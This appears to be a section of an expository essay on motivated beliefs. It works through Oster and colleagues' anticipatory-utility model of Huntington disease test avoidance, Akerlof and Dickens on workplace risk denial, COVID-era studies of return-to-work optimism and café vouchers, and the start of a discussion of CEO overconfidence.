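### What a test takes away

Oster and colleagues explain these findings with a version of Brunnermeier and Parker's theory, in which people hold the beliefs that make them happiest overall. A woman at risk first decides whether to take the test. She then makes plans that suit either a healthy person or a carrier, and lives for a while with her expectations. Finally she finds out the truth. The model uses five quantities:

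- **p** is her true chance of carrying the fault.
- **δ** (delta) is how much her feelings while she waits count, compared with what eventually happens. It lies between 0 and 1.
- **Φ** (phi) is what she loses if she plans for illness and turns out to be healthy.
- **Ω** (omega) is what she loses if she plans for health and turns out to be ill.
- **C** is the cost of the test, including the trouble of taking it.

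Being healthy with the right plans is worth 1, and being ill with the right plans is worth 0. Φ and Ω are both less than 1, so she would rather be healthy with the wrong plans than ill with the right ones.

If she doesn't take the test, she can believe what she likes, but she must plan accordingly. Only two beliefs are worth considering. She can be certain that she is healthy, and plan for health. Or she can plan for illness while holding the most hopeful belief that would still justify doing so, which is a risk of Φ/(Φ + Ω), or 50 per cent if the two losses are equal. She is better off believing that she is healthy as long as her true risk is no higher than

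p* = Φ/(Φ + Ω) + δΦ(1 + Ω)/(Φ + Ω)²

Suppose Φ and Ω are both 0.4 and δ is 0.2. Then p* is 0.5 + 0.175, or 0.675. At a risk of 67.5 per cent, she does equally well whether she is certain that she is healthy or plans for illness. If she is certain that she is healthy, she gets 0.2 while she waits. Her later life is worth 0.325 (her chance of being healthy) minus 0.27 (the expected loss from planning wrongly), so the total is 0.255. If she plans for illness, she gets 0.1 while she waits and expects 0.325 later. Both are reduced by 40 per cent for the wrong plans, so the total is again 0.255. Below 67.5 per cent, she convinces herself that she is healthy. Without anticipatory utility, she would switch to planning for illness at 50 per cent.

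Taking the test means that she will make the right plans but can no longer choose her belief. For a risk up to p*, the value of the test is

p(Ω − δ) − C

If she does not carry the fault, she gains nothing from the test, because she already believed that she was healthy and planned accordingly. If she does carry it, the test spares her the loss Ω but takes away the comfort δ. If her risk is 50%, the test is worth 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2), or 0.10, before subtracting its cost. In the standard model, where δ is zero, it would be worth 0.20. A test that cost the equivalent of 0.15 in money and trouble would be worth taking in the standard model but not in this one.

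If δ is at least as large as Ω, the comfort she would lose is worth at least as much as the better plans she would gain, so she won't take even a free test, whatever her risk. The table gives the value of a free test when Φ and Ω are 0.4.

| True risk | No weight on anticipation (δ = 0) | Some weight (δ = 0.2) | More weight than Ω (δ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.05 |
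| 60% | 0.16 | 0.12 | −0.06 |
| 90% | 0.04 | 0.00 | −0.09 |
| 99% | 0.00 | −0.05 | −0.14 |

The model therefore explains why few people take the test, and why those who do tend to be at higher risk. It also implies that a cheaper test would not attract many more people. In an earlier version of the paper, Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2011) estimated that a free test would raise uptake only from 5 to 10 per cent.

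The model does not fit perfectly, however. With losses of 0.4, a woman would act as though she were healthy at a risk of 90 per cent only if δ were at least 0.46, and then she would never take the test. So the model fits only if some people care much more about anticipation than others, or if losses are above 0.6, which would make planning wrongly more than half as bad as being ill. The model also does not easily explain why people at the highest risk were the most likely to take the test, since in the middle column the value of the test peaks at a risk of 67.5 per cent and then falls. Oster and colleagues suggest that many of these people thought their risk was lower and so believed they had something to learn, but in the model people weigh up the test using their true risk.

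To explain why so many people take the test after they know they are ill, Oster and colleagues include a benefit from having proof in their model, for example to claim disability payments. Someone who is already certain has no comforting belief to lose, so even a small benefit can be enough to make them take the test.

### Could the standard model explain this?

People with accurate beliefs about a high risk might also plan for health, if planning for illness by mistake were much worse than planning for health by mistake. Retiring at 45 and then living to 85 could be a disaster. For someone with a 90 per cent risk to plan for health, the first mistake would have to be at least nine times as bad as the second (Φ ≥ 9Ω). Oster and colleagues asked 300 members of the public whether they would rather retire, or have children, too early or too late. They split 50–50 on retirement, and 57 per cent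 preferred to have children too early. The researchers found no sign of a large asymmetry in these answers, but they admit that this is weak evidence, because the respondents were not at risk and were not asked how strongly they felt.

The standard model's bigger problem is that it doesn't allow for false beliefs. Someone who knew her risk was 99 per cent would not put it at 52. But if people do put it at 52, for whatever reason, the model can explain their decisions. A woman who thinks her risk is about even, and who would lose about as much from either mistake, may as well plan as if she will stay healthy. So the decisions show that the beliefs mattered, but they are not separate evidence that desire produced those beliefs.

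Oster and colleagues find little in their data to distinguish their model from Mayraz's theory of wishful thinking, in which wanting a good outcome directly makes people think it more likely. They prefer their own model because Mayraz's requires a higher cost of testing to explain why so few people take the test, and has difficulty explaining confirmatory tests. Procrastination could also explain low uptake, but not why people with obvious signs of the disease underestimate their risk.

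### Is it desire?

All the participants presumably hoped to be healthy, so the study could not compare them with people who had a different wish. Their beliefs look wishful only if they were too favourable, and for the group as a whole they were not. Participants' estimates of their own risk averaged 42.7 per cent. Researchers later analysed the DNA of 983 people in the study and found that 35.1 per cent carried the fault (Biglan, Shoulson and colleagues, 2016, *Clinical-Genetic Associations in the Prospective Huntington at Risk Observational Study (PHAROS)*). The comparison is rough because the average counts people once for each time they answered, but it suggests that participants were, if anything, slightly too pessimistic.

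Oster and colleagues compare the average risk estimate of people with few signs, 40 per cent, with a true risk of 50 per cent. But 50 per cent is the risk at birth, and the average participant was nearly 42 when the study began. By the researchers' own figures, someone of that age without symptoms has a risk of about 37 per cent, so people with few signs were roughly right about their risk.

This leaves the people with clear signs, who were far too optimistic. People may settle on an estimate of their risk a little below 50 per cent when they are young and hardly change it, whether the news about their health is good or bad. Wishful thinkers should at least accept the good news. Oster and colleagues found much the same pattern after excluding people who simply answered "50", which rules out one kind of lazy answer but not a general failure to update.

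People may also have failed to notice signs that a trained examiner could see. Oster and colleagues allowed for this by using the proportion of known carriers who noticed symptoms at each level to calculate the true risk at that level. However, known carriers probably watch for symptoms more closely than people who think they may be healthy.

### When the illness hides itself

Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, raise a more serious objection. Damage to certain parts of the brain can leave patients unable to recognise their own disabilities, a condition called anosognosia. Some people who are completely paralysed on one side insist that nothing is wrong. Huntington disease damages some of the same brain systems, so it could make people unaware of their symptoms even if they have no wish to deny them.

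Several studies support this. In two of them, patients underestimated their own difficulties across a range of abilities but rated other people's accurately, so they understood what the problems looked like. In another, undiagnosed carriers were less aware of their difficulties the closer they were to diagnosis. McCusker and colleagues followed known carriers who were still well, and found that half of those who developed visible symptoms did not notice them at first. These people knew they had the genetic fault, so they had less reason than most to think themselves healthy.

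Impaired awareness also explains why the proportion of people who saw no risk was highest among those with the most visible symptoms. The model doesn't explain this, because in it people are more likely to give up the belief that they are healthy as their risk rises, so the proportion who see no risk should never go up.

Oster and colleagues also considered whether the disease might have confused people too much to answer properly. They reply that people with fairly mild signs also failed to update, and that confusion would not consistently push answers downwards. This addresses confusion well, but not impaired awareness, which can begin before diagnosis and would push answers downwards.

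McCusker and colleagues also found that people who were unaware of their symptoms were less likely to report depression. Denial may protect people, or people who don't know they are ill may have less to be sad about. Both explanations may be true, and the study of 1,001 people can't distinguish between them.

Impaired awareness may explain why people with signs of the disease hold false beliefs, but it can't explain most of the avoidance of the test. About two thirds of the participants did not carry the fault, so it had not affected their brains, and most of them still preferred not to know.

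### Do beliefs settle after the result?

In Oster and colleagues' model, people can no longer choose what to believe once they have a test result. Stuttgen, Dvoskin and colleagues (2018), in *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease*, examined how beliefs changed in practice, using records of 186 people in an early testing programme at Johns Hopkins University. Participants had marked on a line how likely they thought they were to develop the disease, before the test and at intervals for up to 11 years afterwards.

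The marks of 51 of the 186 people did not move as their test results would suggest. These 51 included 27 of the 56 people who got a bad result, compared with 24 of the other 130. The definition was broad and included people whose marks varied after the result as well as those whose marks didn't change or moved in the wrong direction. Many had taken an older test that was only 95 to 99 per cent accurate.

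Some of these people seem to have been thinking wishfully. In later interviews or clinic notes, three described being optimistic despite a bad result, and one found it hard to accept. Three others hoped for a cure, which is not necessarily irrational, because the question was about developing the disease, not carrying the fault. But there were also errors in the pessimistic direction. Five people could not accept a good result, and nine worried that ordinary mishaps, such as dropping keys, were symptoms.

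If carriers can keep hoping after a bad result, a test takes away less comfort than the model assumes, and more people should be willing to take it. Oster and colleagues similarly suggest that a less accurate test might be more attractive because it would leave room for hope.

### Insurance, effort and the lack of a cure

Americans might reasonably avoid the test for fear of losing their insurance, but this does not seem to be their main reason. Oster and colleagues report that many people paid for the test themselves, probably to keep the result private. However, they also report that Canadians, whose national health and disability plans remove much of this worry, were only slightly more likely to take it (about 7 per cent against 5 per cent). One would expect a much larger gap if insurance were the main obstacle, though the countries may differ in other ways.

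When they joined the study, 20 per cent of participants said the financial cost was an important reason for not taking the test, and 8 per cent said the same of the time it took. About 60 per cent said they preferred to live with uncertainty. They may have wanted to protect a hopeful belief, but someone who correctly put her risk at 50 per cent might also avoid the test for fear of learning that it was 100 per cent.

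According to *Non‐Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic*, many people decline for other reasons, such as worry about the effect on their children or fear of a bad result. A result can also reveal something about relatives who have chosen not to know.

The test is more popular in Britain than in Oster and colleagues' data, but most people at risk still decline it. Baig and colleagues counted 9,407 predictive tests between 1993 and 2014, and estimated that 17.4 per cent of adults at 50 per cent risk had taken one. They argue that many older estimates are too high because they divide the tests from several years by the number of people at risk at one moment, although new people join that group every year. Their own earlier estimate of 18 per cent, after only four years of testing, had this fault. The number of tests fell from about 535 a year in 1994–98 to 362 a year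 afterwards.

The American study left out anyone who had taken the test before the study began. Oster and colleagues argue that this hardly affects their results, because only 5 to 10 per cent of people at risk ever take the test before they have symptoms. If the true figure is closer to the British 17 per cent, the study left out more people who wanted to know than they assumed.

Not everyone who goes untested has declined the test. Some don't know that a relative has been diagnosed, and others may find the counselling appointments hard to reach. Among those who took the test and gave their reasons, 70.5 per cent wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7 per cent wanted to plan for the future.

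The most common explanation for low uptake is that doctors can't slow the disease. *Huntington's disease*, a guide for general physicians, gives this as the main reason why fewer than 20 per cent of British people at risk ask for the test. In the standard model, the lack of a treatment would make the result less useful but wouldn't give anyone a reason to refuse a free test, so to explain refusal one also has to assume that people find bad news painful.

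Doctors may soon have a treatment. HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* reports that in November 2026 the American drug regulator accepted an application to approve a gene therapy meant to slow the disease, with a decision due by 1 May 2027. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* reports that patients on the high dose still showed signs of slower decline after four years, although the comparison with untreated patients is complicated. If the regulator approves the therapy, more people will probably take the test, but that alone would not show which model is right, because a treatment makes the result more useful in every model.

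### Other tests that people avoid

People are less likely to avoid information about illnesses that doctors can treat. Offer, Oglanova and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance*, combined 92 studies and six survey datasets covering 564,497 people in 25 countries. They estimated that 41 per cent of people avoid, or are likely to avoid, information about Alzheimer's disease and 40 per cent about Huntington disease, compared with 32 per cent for HIV, 29 per cent for cancer and 24 per cent for diabetes. These estimates are uncertain. The Alzheimer's figure comes from only three studies, and the true figure could be anywhere from 2 to 81 per cent.

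Offer and colleagues' figure of 40 per cent declining the test for Huntington disease looks low, since more than 80 per cent of British people at risk have not taken it. This is probably partly because their figure includes what people said they would do, and Oster and colleagues note that people are more willing to take a hypothetical test than a real one.

Anxiety was only weakly correlated with avoidance in these studies (0.14). Feeling overwhelmed by information (0.26) and expecting other people's disapproval (0.36) were more strongly correlated with it. Fear may still matter, because anxiety may lead some people to avoid a test and others to seek one, which would weaken the overall correlation. But much information avoidance seems to have little to do with protecting a hopeful belief.

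Oster and colleagues found some evidence from other diseases that untested people seem to behave like people with good results. Mutations in the BRCA genes greatly raise a woman's risk of breast and ovarian cancer. In one study, women who learned that they had a mutation went for more cancer screening, while those who learned that they didn't have one did not change their behavior. In another, untested women were about as likely to have their ovaries removed as women who had tested negative. Studies in Africa and the United States found that people took fewer sexual risks after a positive HIV test but didn't change after a negative one. However, ordinary inertia would produce much the same pattern.

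Thornton found that 20 per cent of participants in Malawi did not collect their HIV results, although they would have been paid to do so. Cost can't explain this, but stigma could, since other people might see them at the clinic.

Schünemann, Strulik and Trimborn (2020), in *Anticipation of Deteriorating Health and Information Avoidance*, model health and spending over a lifetime. They calculate that a 20-year-old at risk of Huntington disease would pay about $130,000, or five years' wages, to avoid the test, though this is a modelled amount, not an observed payment. In the same model, women on average wages take a test for hereditary breast and ovarian cancer, while those too poor to afford treatment avoid it.

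The economists Ganguly and Tasoff came closer to varying what people dread. They let participants pay to avoid a blood test for herpes, and found that about three times as many avoided the test for type 2, the more feared virus, as for type 1. The blood test is equally unpleasant for either virus, so the trouble of taking it can't explain the difference. But people who learn that they have type 2, which usually spreads through sex, may feel obliged to tell their partners, and some may have paid to avoid that conversation.

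## Workers' beliefs about danger at work

In *The Economic Consequences of Cognitive Dissonance* (1982), George Akerlof and William Dickens argued that workers who accept danger in return for a wage may turn down protection that is worth having. A worker in a dangerous job has to live with the fear of an accident. She can calm herself by coming to believe that the job is safe, but then she sees no reason to pay for safety equipment.

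Suppose the job carries a 10 per cent chance each year of an accident that would mean a loss of 100 to her, in units that put money, injury and fear on one scale. No protection is on sale in her first year, so she runs the risk whatever she believes. If she accepts the truth, she spends that year afraid, which is a loss of 6. In the second year a device that prevents the accident goes on sale for 5, and it is worth buying because it saves her an expected loss of 10. The table leaves out the accident risk in the first year because it is the same in every row.

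| | Fear in year 1 | Device in year 2 | Expected accident cost in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She faces the truth and buys the device | 6 | 5 | 0 | 11 |
| She believes the job is safe and buys nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| She believes the job is safe, but a rule makes her buy the device | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

She ends up slightly better off fooling herself than facing the truth, even though she then turns down a device worth more than its price. The rule lets her keep the comforting belief and still have the protection, which halves her costs. In the standard model the rule would not help her, because she would buy the device anyway.

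She probably won't be grateful for the rule, since she thinks she is paying 5 to prevent an accident that won't happen. The workers the rule helps most may therefore be the least interested in it. Yang (2025) cites Akerlof and Dickens for a similar point, that people who go into risky industries may gradually get used to the danger and care less about safety regulations.

The result depends on the numbers chosen. She refuses the device because her peace of mind is worth 6 to her and the device saves her only 5 on balance. If the device cost 3, its price and her lost peace of mind would total 9, and she would buy it. The result also depends on beliefs being hard to change. If she could drop her comforting belief as soon as the device went on sale, she would be calm in the first year and safe in the second without any rule.

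The result also depends on the table's assumption that fear is all or nothing. If fear instead rises in proportion to the chance of an accident she believes in, she can settle on believing it is 5 per cent, which is just high enough to make the device seem worth buying. Her fear is then equivalent to a loss of 3 and the device costs 5, for a total of 8, which is less than she would lose by fooling herself completely. She would refuse the device only if her fear on accepting the true chance were equivalent to a loss of more than 10. The argument therefore works best for workers who are very frightened, or who can't be just a little afraid.

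### What workers know about their risks

The economist W. Kip Viscusi has argued that workers understand their risks fairly well. In 1979 he found that workers in more dangerous industries saw more danger in their jobs, and that those who saw danger earned extra pay for it.

Viscusi and Charles O'Connor then tested how workers respond to new information, in *Adaptive Responses to Chemical Labeling* (1984). They showed chemical workers a warning label and asked them to imagine that the substance on it would replace the one they worked with. Labels for dangerous substances such as asbestos raised both the workers' estimates of their risk and the pay they wanted. A label for baking soda lowered their risk estimates.

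These workers clearly took in the information on the labels, but they were judging an imaginary change in their work and had no reason yet to make themselves comfortable with it. Akerlof and Dickens's worker, by contrast, has already spent a frightening year in her job. The 1979 result is also consistent with denial, because if workers in every industry put their risk at half its true level, their estimates would still rise with the real danger.

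Other evidence comes from wages. If workers know that a job is dangerous, employers should have to pay more to fill it, a premium economists call a compensating wage differential. In *Job Safety*, Viscusi puts these premiums at about $245 billion a year in the United States (in 2004 dollars), or 5 per cent of all wages. According to a 1991 article from the Cato Institute, a think tank, firms pay $3 million to $6 million in extra wages for each expected death. For example, if 10,000 workers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying in a year, one death is expected, and each worker earns an extra $300 to $600.

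Other researchers doubt these figures. Seabury, Reville and colleagues (2005) report in *How Can Behavioral Economics Inform Research on Workplace Injuries?* that studies generally find a pay premium for the risk of death but have mixed results for the risk of injury. One difficulty is that people who don't mind danger take the dangerous jobs and ask for little extra pay. A 1980 study by Brown that allowed for such differences between workers found little evidence of a premium, but a 1988 study by Garen that dealt with the problem in another way found a large one.

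*Risk without reward* (2023), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the more basic objection that the most dangerous jobs pay very little and well-paid jobs are usually safe, so any simple comparison shows that danger goes with low pay. Researchers find a premium for danger only after adjusting for other differences between jobs and workers, and the result depends on which differences they adjust for.

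Even a solid wage premium for dangerous work would not refute Akerlof and Dickens's model, because the worker in it may know the risk when she accepts the job, and she talks herself out of her fear afterwards.

Workers' beliefs about risk also matter to governments, which use wage premiums to decide how much to spend on preventing deaths. If workers accept $400 a year for a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, economists infer that they value preventing one death among them at $4 million. But if the workers think the chance is only 1 in 20,000, their choice implies a value of $8 million, and a government that uses the lower figure will reject safety measures that workers would want. *Behavioral Bias in Occupational Fatality Risk*, a 2021 working paper, connects biased beliefs about death at work with this method of valuing lives.

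### Getting used to danger

Seabury and colleagues cite studies in which workers judged their risks fairly accurately, and others in which they gave too little weight to the dangers of routine tasks. Rundmo surveyed 915 workers on eight Norwegian oil platforms and found that they mostly associated danger with disasters and major accidents, not with their routine tasks. Zimolong found that construction workers overestimated the risks of tasks they rarely did and underestimated those of everyday ones. Railway shunters, who couple and uncouple train cars, overestimated the risks of tasks with a dangerous reputation and underestimated those of routine ones.

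Wishful thinking could explain why workers play down routine risks, which they have to live with every day. But it doesn't easily explain why they exaggerate the risk of disasters, which are more frightening. Seabury and colleagues prefer the simpler explanation that people judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, and everyday dangers stop being remarkable.

Workers can also underestimate a danger even when they learn correctly from experience. Suppose two plants have 100 workers each. Every year, each worker has a 5 per cent chance of an accident in the dangerous plant and a 1 per cent chance in the safer one. Workers don't know which plant they have joined and think the two equally likely, so they all start with an estimate of 3 per cent. After ten years, each worker uses Bayes' rule to revise that estimate based on their own accidents.

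| | Dangerous plant (true risk 5%) | Safer plant (true risk 1%) | Their estimate of the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who have had no accident | 60 | 90 | 2.6% |
| Workers who have had an accident | 40 | 10 | 4.2% |

If the workers who have had accidents quit, those left in the dangerous plant will estimate their risk at about half its true level, even though none of them has reasoned badly or believed something because it was comforting. The remaining workers in the safer plant will overestimate their risk by an even larger proportion. The underestimate would look like denial to a researcher who surveyed only the dangerous plant.

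Workers do seem to learn and leave in this way. Viscusi found that many accept jobs whose risks they don't fully understand, learn about the risks at work, and quit if the wage doesn't make up for them. The Cato Institute article attributes a third of all quitting in manufacturing to hazards at work. But the example assumes that workers learn only from their own accidents. In a real plant of 100 people with five accidents a year, most workers would hear about their coworkers' accidents, and good luck alone wouldn't keep them thinking that their job was fairly safe.

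When people in dangerous jobs say in surveys that their work is safe, it is hard to know whether they are in denial, have had good experiences, or are the ones who stayed after workers with bad experiences left. To isolate the effect of desire, researchers need to compare workers who face the same danger and have the same information but differ in how much they want to feel safe.

### Called back in May 2020

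Orhun, Cohn and Raymond (2024), in *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk*, surveyed Americans who were at home during the first COVID-19 lockdowns and would have to return to their workplaces on a date they had not chosen. The nearer the date, the more optimistic workers were about how much returning would add to their risk of infection and how ill they would become if infected.

Orhun and colleagues ran four waves of the survey between 6 and 25 May 2020. To qualify, people had to have worked outside the home before the pandemic, be on furlough or working from home when surveyed, and be required to return. This ruled out anyone who could decide when to go back, could keep working from home, or thought they might not return. In all, 3,904 people qualified. The researchers left out 21 who had already tested positive for the virus and 6 who gave invalid postcodes.

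These rules remove the most obvious problem with studying dangerous work, which is that people choose it. In an ordinary survey, the workers who have gone back may have done so because they never worried much. Here, everybody was still at home and had to go back.

Two hairdressers in the same town might answer the survey on the same day, one due back at her salon on Monday and the other in July. They have seen the same news and face the same virus, and their return dates tell them nothing about how dangerous the infection is. But the first has to cope with her fear now, while the second can put off thinking about it. If fear influences beliefs, the first should be more optimistic, and workers due back sooner were indeed more optimistic. Orhun and colleagues' model of anticipatory utility predicts this because the appeal of a comforting belief changes as the event gets closer.

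Few local infections probably don't explain why people due back soon felt safer at work. If employers had reopened first in places with few infections, these people should have felt safer at home too, but they felt less safe there. *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2022) gives Orhun's explanation. People who are staying at home like to think that home is safe and that they are lucky not to be at work. People about to go back tell themselves that work is not so bad, and that home was probably not as safe as they had thought.

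A worker who dreads the extra danger of going back to work can make it look smaller by lowering her estimate of the risk there or by raising her estimate of the risk at home. The second is an odd way to find comfort, because she is still at home now and will go back there every evening. The change in beliefs about home looks more like making the best of a situation she can't avoid. An early version of the paper was titled *Sweet Lemons* (2021), after the reverse of sour grapes, in which people talk up what they are stuck with.

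People aged 60 or over and people with medical conditions that made the virus more dangerous became more optimistic than others as their return to work approached. Orhun suggests that they were the most anxious about going back and so had the most to gain from feeling better. Mayraz's model and Caplin and Leahy's both predict this. It also fits Brunnermeier and Parker's model, because these workers had to return whatever they believed, so optimism could not lead them to a bad decision about returning. In the laboratory, however, Engelmann and colleagues found that a loss of £5 produced hardly more wishful thinking than a loss of 10p. The results may differ because infection is far more frightening than losing £5.

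A simpler explanation is also possible, because people at high medical risk probably started with higher estimates, which had more room to fall. If everyone cut their estimate by a tenth, someone who started at 60 per cent would drop by 6 points, and someone who started at 30 per cent would drop by 3.

Findings about subgroups can also disappear between versions of a study. *Sweet Lemons* reported that the shift was larger among people who dislike risk and among those more likely to become severely ill. According to the university's 2022 account, the researchers found no differences by risk aversion, gender, education, income or political beliefs. The larger shift among people at high medical risk appears in every version, which makes it more believable.

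### Other reasons for optimism as the date approaches

Employers who were about to reopen may have written to their staff about masks, screens and distancing. If so, it was reasonable for workers due back soon to be optimistic about safety at work. But a plastic screen doesn't make the virus milder for those who catch it or make home more dangerous, so learning about the workplace can't explain why these workers also came to believe those two things.

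Selection is a harder alternative explanation to rule out, even though Orhun and colleagues designed the study to control for it. The survey excluded people who thought they might not return to work. A frightened worker might have quit as her return date approached, or persuaded her manager to let her stay at home, and so no longer qualified. The workers most likely to do this are those who think work is much more dangerous than home, those who expect to become very ill, and those with medical conditions. Without them, the people still due back soon would look more optimistic about work, more pessimistic about home and less worried about severe illness, even if nobody had changed their mind.

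The table compares the explanations. The entries are inferences from how each one works.

| As the return date approaches | People calm their fear | Employers reassure staff | Frightened workers drop out | People make the best of what they can't avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work seems less risky | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Illness seems less severe | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Home seems more risky | Only if they dread the extra risk | No | Yes | Yes |
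| The shift is larger for people at high medical risk | Yes | Not clearly | Yes | Not clearly |

Selection could produce the whole pattern only if many workers avoided returning at the last moment. That seems unlikely for people who, weeks earlier, would have said they had no choice. Jobs were scarce in May 2020, and a worker who refused to go back could lose her unemployment benefits as well as her job. A more direct test would be to ask the same people repeatedly as their return date approached, which would show whether individuals changed their minds.

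### Less pessimistic, but not too optimistic

Orhun and colleagues found that people due back at work soon were more optimistic than people due back later. The more optimistic group didn't necessarily underestimate the danger, because most Americans seem to have overestimated it enormously in the same month.

For *Risk Perceptions and Protective Behaviors*, Bundorf, DeMatteis and colleagues (2021) mailed survey invitations to 13,590 randomly chosen American addresses, and 1,222 people completed the survey between 7 and 26 May 2020. Respondents estimated their chance of catching the coronavirus during various activities. The average estimate was 40 per cent for grocery shopping and 62 per cent for shared transport such as buses and flights. By the end of May, the United States had reported about 1.8 million cases since the pandemic began, or roughly 0.5 per cent of the population. Testing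 missed many infections, but even if the true number was ten times higher, only about one American in twenty had caught the virus in any setting.

People use percentages loosely in surveys, and between 15 and 30 per cent of these respondents answered "50". Some may have meant only that they were worried. But Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues (2020) also found, in *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, that people thought COVID-19 was far more infectious and dangerous than experts did.

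Suppose a worker puts her risk at 60 per cent a month before she returns to work and at 50 per cent in the final week, while the true risk is closer to 1 per cent. Her wish to feel safe has made her estimate more accurate, but she still greatly overestimates the danger, so her belief is motivated without being wishful thinking.

People were better at judging relative risks. Bundorf and colleagues found that people's estimates varied across places and groups roughly as actual infections and their outcomes did. So a person can correctly sense that she is at greater risk than her neighbour while both exaggerate the danger.

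It is hard to tell whether more optimism made the returning workers less careful. In Bundorf and colleagues' survey, people who thought their risk was higher were more likely to cut back on activities such as eating out, which suggests that more optimistic workers would take fewer precautions. But Akesson and colleagues found that people who believed the virus was more infectious were less willing to protect themselves, perhaps because they thought they would catch it anyway. Telling people what experts believed partly corrected their estimates of how infectious it was.

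Orhun suggests that health officials should aim their information campaigns at workers at high medical risk just before they return to work, because beliefs shift most in that group and at that time. Such a campaign could easily go wrong if the workers were already too frightened. A useful message would explain how the danger at work compares with the danger at home, and what workers can do about it.

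### Paying people to take a risk

Orhun and colleagues could not choose their respondents' return dates, but Islam (2021), in *Motivated Risk Assessments*, assigned the motive at random. During the pandemic, Islam gave students at Lund University in Sweden a voucher for a local café, worth about $2 for half of them and about $12 for the other half. The experiment was not about work, but the vouchers resemble danger pay because they reward people for taking a risk without giving any information about it.

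The 434 students who completed the study were aged 18 to 30 and had no medical condition that put them at special risk. They answered questions about café visits before they knew about the voucher, and again 15 days later, after it had expired. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated how worried they would be for their own health, how worried they would be about passing on the virus, and how dangerous a visit was overall. Students who wanted to use the voucher had to activate it on their phones, and the same three questions then appeared without warning, just before they went in.

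The larger voucher worked as an incentive. Of the 218 students who received it, 107 used it, compared with 19 of the 216 who received the smaller one. The larger voucher also raised the share who visited any café or restaurant by 13 percentage points, so it drew in some students who would not otherwise have gone to one.

The size of the voucher also affected how dangerous students thought café visits were. Infections in the region rose during the study, and students with the small voucher came to see the visits as slightly more dangerous, while those with the large voucher came to see them as less dangerous. The two groups' beliefs moved apart by 0.24 standard deviations. This is a modest difference, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to a point where about 60 per cent of people saw more danger than she did.

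Students' worry about infecting others changed by 0.28 standard deviations, but their worry about their own health changed by only 0.10, which could be due to chance. Islam suggests that the risk to others is more abstract and harder to work out, so it is easier to reach a convenient answer about it. Another possible reason is that healthy young people had little fear for themselves to begin with.

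The students' lower ratings do not seem to come from something they learned at the café, such as that it was quiet. The 126 who used their voucher already rated the danger 0.33 standard deviations lower when they activated it than they had at the start, and their ratings hardly changed after the visit. They could not have seen how busy the café was by then, because its tables were upstairs, and the drop was the same on busy and quiet occasions. The students with the large voucher did not report looking up more information, following more news or talking more to other participants. The drop came mainly from students who sat inside, who had a more dangerous visit to justify than those who bought takeaway.

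This evidence about timing is weaker than the rest of the experiment. Only the students who decided to go answered the surprise questions, and people are more likely to go out on a day when they feel less worried, so their ratings would be low at that moment even without wishful thinking. But if that were the full explanation, their worry should have returned to its usual level by the final survey, and it had not.

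Most of the questions were about worry, and students were not paid for accuracy. Islam therefore added a question on which two randomly chosen students could earn up to about $65: what percentage of new infections came from visits to cafés and restaurants? The average answer fell from 20.9 to 19.0 per cent among students with the small voucher and from 22.7 to 17.5 per cent among those with the large one. The second fall is 3.3 points larger, which is unlikely to be chance. But the students with the large voucher happened to start 1.8 points higher, before they had heard of any voucher, which accounts for more than half of the difference. At the end the groups were only 1.5 points apart, which could easily be chance. The paid question therefore gives the main result only limited support.

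### Fear or self-justification

Engelmann and colleagues cite Orhun's and Islam's studies together as evidence that greater exposure to the virus makes people more optimistic about infection, but the two probably involve different motives. Orhun's workers had no choice, and so no decision to defend. They became more optimistic about their own health, which fits an attempt to calm their fear. Islam's students could have stayed at home, and they mostly played down the danger to others, so they were probably justifying their choice.

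Two more of Islam's results point towards self-justification. The effect was large among students who scored high on altruism, and small enough to be due to chance among the rest. People who care little about infecting others have less to justify. Students with the large voucher also misremembered their first answers about the danger of cafés as lower than they had been, although Islam offered a reward for correct recall. Misremembering in this way lets people avoid noticing that they have changed their minds.

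Akerlof and Dickens's worker chose her job and is afraid of it, so she could be both defending her choice and calming her fear. If she is calming her fear, better protection from an employer or regulator should help her see the risk clearly, because it leaves her less to fear. If she is defending her choice, danger pay might make matters worse by giving her another reason to think the work is safe. Islam's vouchers suggest that money can have this effect, but they were worth $12 at most and paid for a pleasant afternoon. Danger pay might instead remind workers of the danger.

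Islam also tested whether facts help. A random half of the students read a short summary, based on academic research, of how COVID-19 can harm young adults in the long term and how their behaviour endangers older people. Those who read it rated café visits about 0.2 standard deviations more dangerous, and the difference remained two weeks later. But they were no less likely to play down the danger when they had the large voucher, and no less likely to visit a café. Viscusi and O'Connor's chemical workers also took warnings seriously, but they had no incentive to ignore the label. If Islam's result carries over to dangerous jobs, warnings would make workers more worried on average without stopping them from playing down the risks they have a reason to take, which would strengthen the case for a rule about equipment.

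## Chief executives and managers who overrate their firms and themselves

Workers who play down danger mostly risk their own health, whereas a chief executive who expects too much of her company risks its shareholders' money. Chief executives' private expectations are hard to find out, and those who sound confident in public may only be trying to reassure investors. In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, Malmendier and Tate (2004) looked instead at what chief executives did with their own money. This work and a later study of shop managers give good evidence that many people in charge are too optimistic, but the evidence that they are optimistic because they want to be is much weaker.

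### Holding on to a winning bet

Large American companies pay their chief executives partly in stock options. An option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, usually the share price on the day the company granted the option. It typically lasts ten years, and the executive can use it after about four. If the share price has risen by then, she can exercise the option (buy the share at the fixed price) and sell the share at once for a profit.

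An outside investor has little reason to exercise an option early, because she can spread her risk over many companies. A chief executive can't sell her options and isn't allowed to protect herself by betting against her company's shares. Her pay, reputation and other shares also depend on the company. Once her options have gained a lot, she should usually take the profit and invest it elsewhere.

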